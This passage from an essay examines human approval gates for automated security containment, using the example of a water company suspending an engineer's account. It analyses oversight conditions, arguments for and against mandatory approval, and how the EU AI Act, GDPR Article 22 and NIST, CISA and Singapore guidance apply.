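| Self-control | The person can concentrate, decide and follow through | The analyst is rested and has one request to answer | The analyst has been awake for 20 hours |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk and gives due weight to everyone affected | The analyst weighs the intrusion against the flood | The analyst's bonus depends on closing cases quickly |

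Sterz and colleagues treat a person who meets the first three conditions as morally responsible for the outcome, so the table is also useful for judging whether blame is fair. Several people can share responsibility, and if the analyst saw only a score, much of it belongs to whoever designed the request.

Time pressure can undermine both knowledge and the power to intervene, but a quick decision can still be effective. The paper gives the example of someone who hits the stop button by reflex when a factory robot is about to injure a worker. That person can see the danger, while the analyst sees only records of a sign-in, which look much the same whether the engineer or a thief is using the account.

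Intentions matter more in security than in many other fields, because the person approving may be a dishonest employee or an intruder using an approver's login. Honest approvers can also lose interest in the work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions and recommends making the job motivating and satisfying, but acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions.

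These conditions come from conceptual analysis, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. An alert, well-informed and well-meaning analyst could still approve half of all mistaken suspensions. The conditions help a company find out why a gate fails, but it needs tests with known answers to measure how often the gate fails.

### What is different about security

Most of this research concerns systems whose errors are accidental. An intruder can choose to attack on a stormy Sunday, or sign in through a computer in the engineer's home town so that the login looks normal. People and software that handle accidental errors well may therefore do much worse against someone who is trying to fool them.

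Many containment actions are also easier to undo than the decisions Green studied. An analyst can restore an account in seconds, while a court can't give back months that someone spent in jail. However, restoring the account won't undo a flood that has already happened.

Waiting is also more likely to affect the outcome in security than in court. A judge who wants more information can often postpone a hearing, but an analyst cannot pause an incident.

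In this case, a narrower action than suspending the account avoids much of the dilemma. The software could end the foreign session and require a new sign-in confirmed on the engineer's company phone. This would lock out a thief who had only her password and let her return to work within a minute or two. The analyst could then call her before deciding whether to suspend the account. If her phone is also missing or compromised, the company needs a second engineer who can take over the pumps.

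### The case for mandatory approval and the case against

Supporters of mandatory approval can argue that it makes someone answerable. If software acts alone and floods a street, each department can blame another. The best reply is that a manager who authorises the action in advance is as easy to identify as an analyst who approves it at 02:40, and has had more time to think. This reply works only if the manager is actually held to account for individual mistakes.

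A stronger argument for approval is that the analyst may know something the software doesn't, such as that there is a storm or that the engineer mentioned a trip. The company could connect the software to the weather forecast and the shift rota, but it can't anticipate every fact that might matter. Approval is therefore most useful for rare and disruptive actions, where an unusual fact is most likely to change the decision.

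A suspension also affects the engineer's rights. She may lose a shift's pay and be suspected of something she didn't do. Approval by an analyst who never speaks to her gives her little protection. She may be better off with a phone line to someone who can restore her account at night, and a rule against treating the suspension as evidence of misconduct. If the company wants to end her contract, a person should hear her side before deciding.

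The main argument against mandatory approval is delay, because the fastest intruders finish before anyone can read a request. Supporters can reply that a holding action gives a human time to decide. That is convincing where a suitable holding action exists, but the rule then no longer requires approval for every action. If the holding action also needs approval, the delay remains.

Opponents also argue that human approval creates false assurance. Supporters can answer that a reviewer who catches half the mistakes is better than no reviewer, and that the company can measure the reviewer's performance. But the reviewer is an improvement only if catching those mistakes prevents more harm than the delay causes, and if managers don't use the reviewer as a reason to buy worse software or cut other safeguards.

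On balance, these arguments support requiring a human decision before severe or lasting actions, but they give much less support for requiring one before a brief action that the engineer can reverse herself.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires a company that provides an AI system classed as high-risk to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

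Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a veto window or a quick reversal could be enough if it gave the overseer a real chance to prevent harm. Sterz and colleagues criticise the article as a loose collection of requirements, some as specific as a stop button and others very vague. They expect that courts will have to decide what effective oversight means.

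These duties may not apply to the water company's software. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. But recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also exclude them, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing. The draft appeared on 19 May 2026 and was open for comment until 23 June. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) says that such guidelines aren't binding, but that authorities will probably use them as a benchmark.

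The exclusion may not hold, because it appears in a recital, and recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, provides that an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The new wording has no exception for cybersecurity. If a mistaken suspension could cause a flood, someone could argue that the software meets this definition. The company would have a good answer if the software only controls access to accounts, but a weaker one if it also operates pumps.

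A security tool could also be high-risk because the Act covers certain AI used as a safety component in regulated products. McCann FitzGerald notes that this route remains open even when the infrastructure category doesn't apply. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that the Commission earlier applied this approach to wireless devices. The July amendment narrows the route by excluding products that need an outside assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety.

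Employment is another high-risk category, and it includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. Software that only checks whether a login has been stolen probably falls outside it. A tool that scores the engineer's conduct over several months to predict whether she will steal data is much closer to being covered. Recital 55 wouldn't settle the question, because its exclusion concerns safety components of infrastructure.

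The July amendment also postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 14, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as infrastructure and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system on the market before the relevant date generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. If a maker updates its security software every week, it may be hard to say when the design has changed enough to end the exemption.

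Organisations that provide or use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, whether or not the software is high-risk. These measures must take into account the staff's training and the people the system affects. The amendment clarifies that organisations don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The water company could reasonably teach analysts how often the software is wrong about unfamiliar sign-ins and how to restore an account.

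### When suspending an account becomes a decision about a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and the July amendment leaves it unchanged. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A containment action can fall under Article 22 only if it is decided solely by automated processing and has such an effect on a person.

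A ten-minute suspension probably doesn't affect the engineer significantly, but a three-week suspension that costs her most of her income probably does. Between these extremes, the effect depends on the length of the suspension, the lost pay and any disciplinary consequences. Blocking an internet address or isolating a shared server is less likely to count, because the decision isn't usually about a particular person.

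In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 of the GDPR to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Because the drivers lost access to work, the ruling is more relevant to a contractor's long suspension than to an employee's brief lockout.

An approval gate takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the approver actually makes the decision. Green quotes guidance from European data protection authorities, which says oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and from the UK regulator, which says a rubber stamp isn't enough. The approver needs the authority and competence to disagree and should consider all the relevant information. If the gate suspends the account automatically when nobody answers, no person has made that decision, even though the company's policy calls the process human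 approval.

Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person gives explicit consent. Recital 71 mentions the security and reliability of a service as a purpose for which a law might authorise such decisions, but doesn't itself grant permission. Consent is a weak basis at work because an employee may feel unable to refuse.

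When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person must be able to get human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Green objects that such rights put the burden on people who have already been harmed, and that remedies can be slow. The company can reduce the problem by contacting the engineer as soon as it suspends her, through a channel that doesn't require the suspended account, and by having someone review the case within the hour whether or not she complains.

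Article 32 of the GDPR requires appropriate security for personal data, so a company might also have to explain why it left a stolen account open all night for lack of an approver. A sensible way to reconcile the two duties is to restrict the account automatically for a short time and have a person promptly decide on any longer suspension, though no general rule makes every such arrangement lawful.

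### What official guidance advises

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes widely used security guidance that is generally voluntary for private companies. Its current guide to incident response is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, 2025). The guide separates recommendations from weaker "considerations", and the difference matters for human approval.

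In its guide, NIST suggests that organisations consider letting software automatically quarantine malware, move a compromised machine to an isolated network or stop an infected program. They might also consider letting internet and cloud providers contain some attacks automatically on their behalf. NIST more firmly recommends that incident handlers be able to choose and carry out containment themselves, instead of or in addition to automation. The guide doesn't recommend human approval before every automatic action.

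The water company could follow this advice with either an approval gate or automatic suspension, provided that its analysts can also suspend and restore accounts by hand. NIST notes that manual choices may be easier and faster with criteria prepared in advance. These can include how long a measure should last, from an emergency workaround removed within hours to a permanent fix. NIST also recommends against handling incidents in order of arrival, so the engineer's case shouldn't wait behind five infected laptops.

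According to the guide, responders sometimes delay containment on purpose to watch an intruder and gather evidence. It recommends discussing this with the legal department first and warns that the intruder could gain more access or reach other systems. Delaying containment would be a poor choice if the intruder had access to water pumps.

Guidance on industrial systems puts more weight on human control. In December 2025, CISA and Australia's cybersecurity agency, with partners in other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep people involved in important decisions, to plan for the AI to fail safely, and not to rely on language models for safety decisions. The advice isn't binding and mainly concerns AI built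 into industrial operations, but it is relevant to a security tool that can cut off a controller or the only engineer who can adjust it.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), also voluntary, addresses AI agents more directly. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access and to set checkpoints for human approval, particularly for high-stakes or irreversible actions. By that standard, an agent could end the suspicious session on its own, but suspending the engineer's account during a storm would be a good point to require approval.

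EU law may later impose firmer duties on AI in factory machines. The July amendment removed machinery from the part of the AI Act where Article 14 applies directly and requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer planning a security agent that can stop a machine should track changes to both laws, because the agent's mistakes could injure someone on the factory floor even if its makers describe it as cybersecurity.
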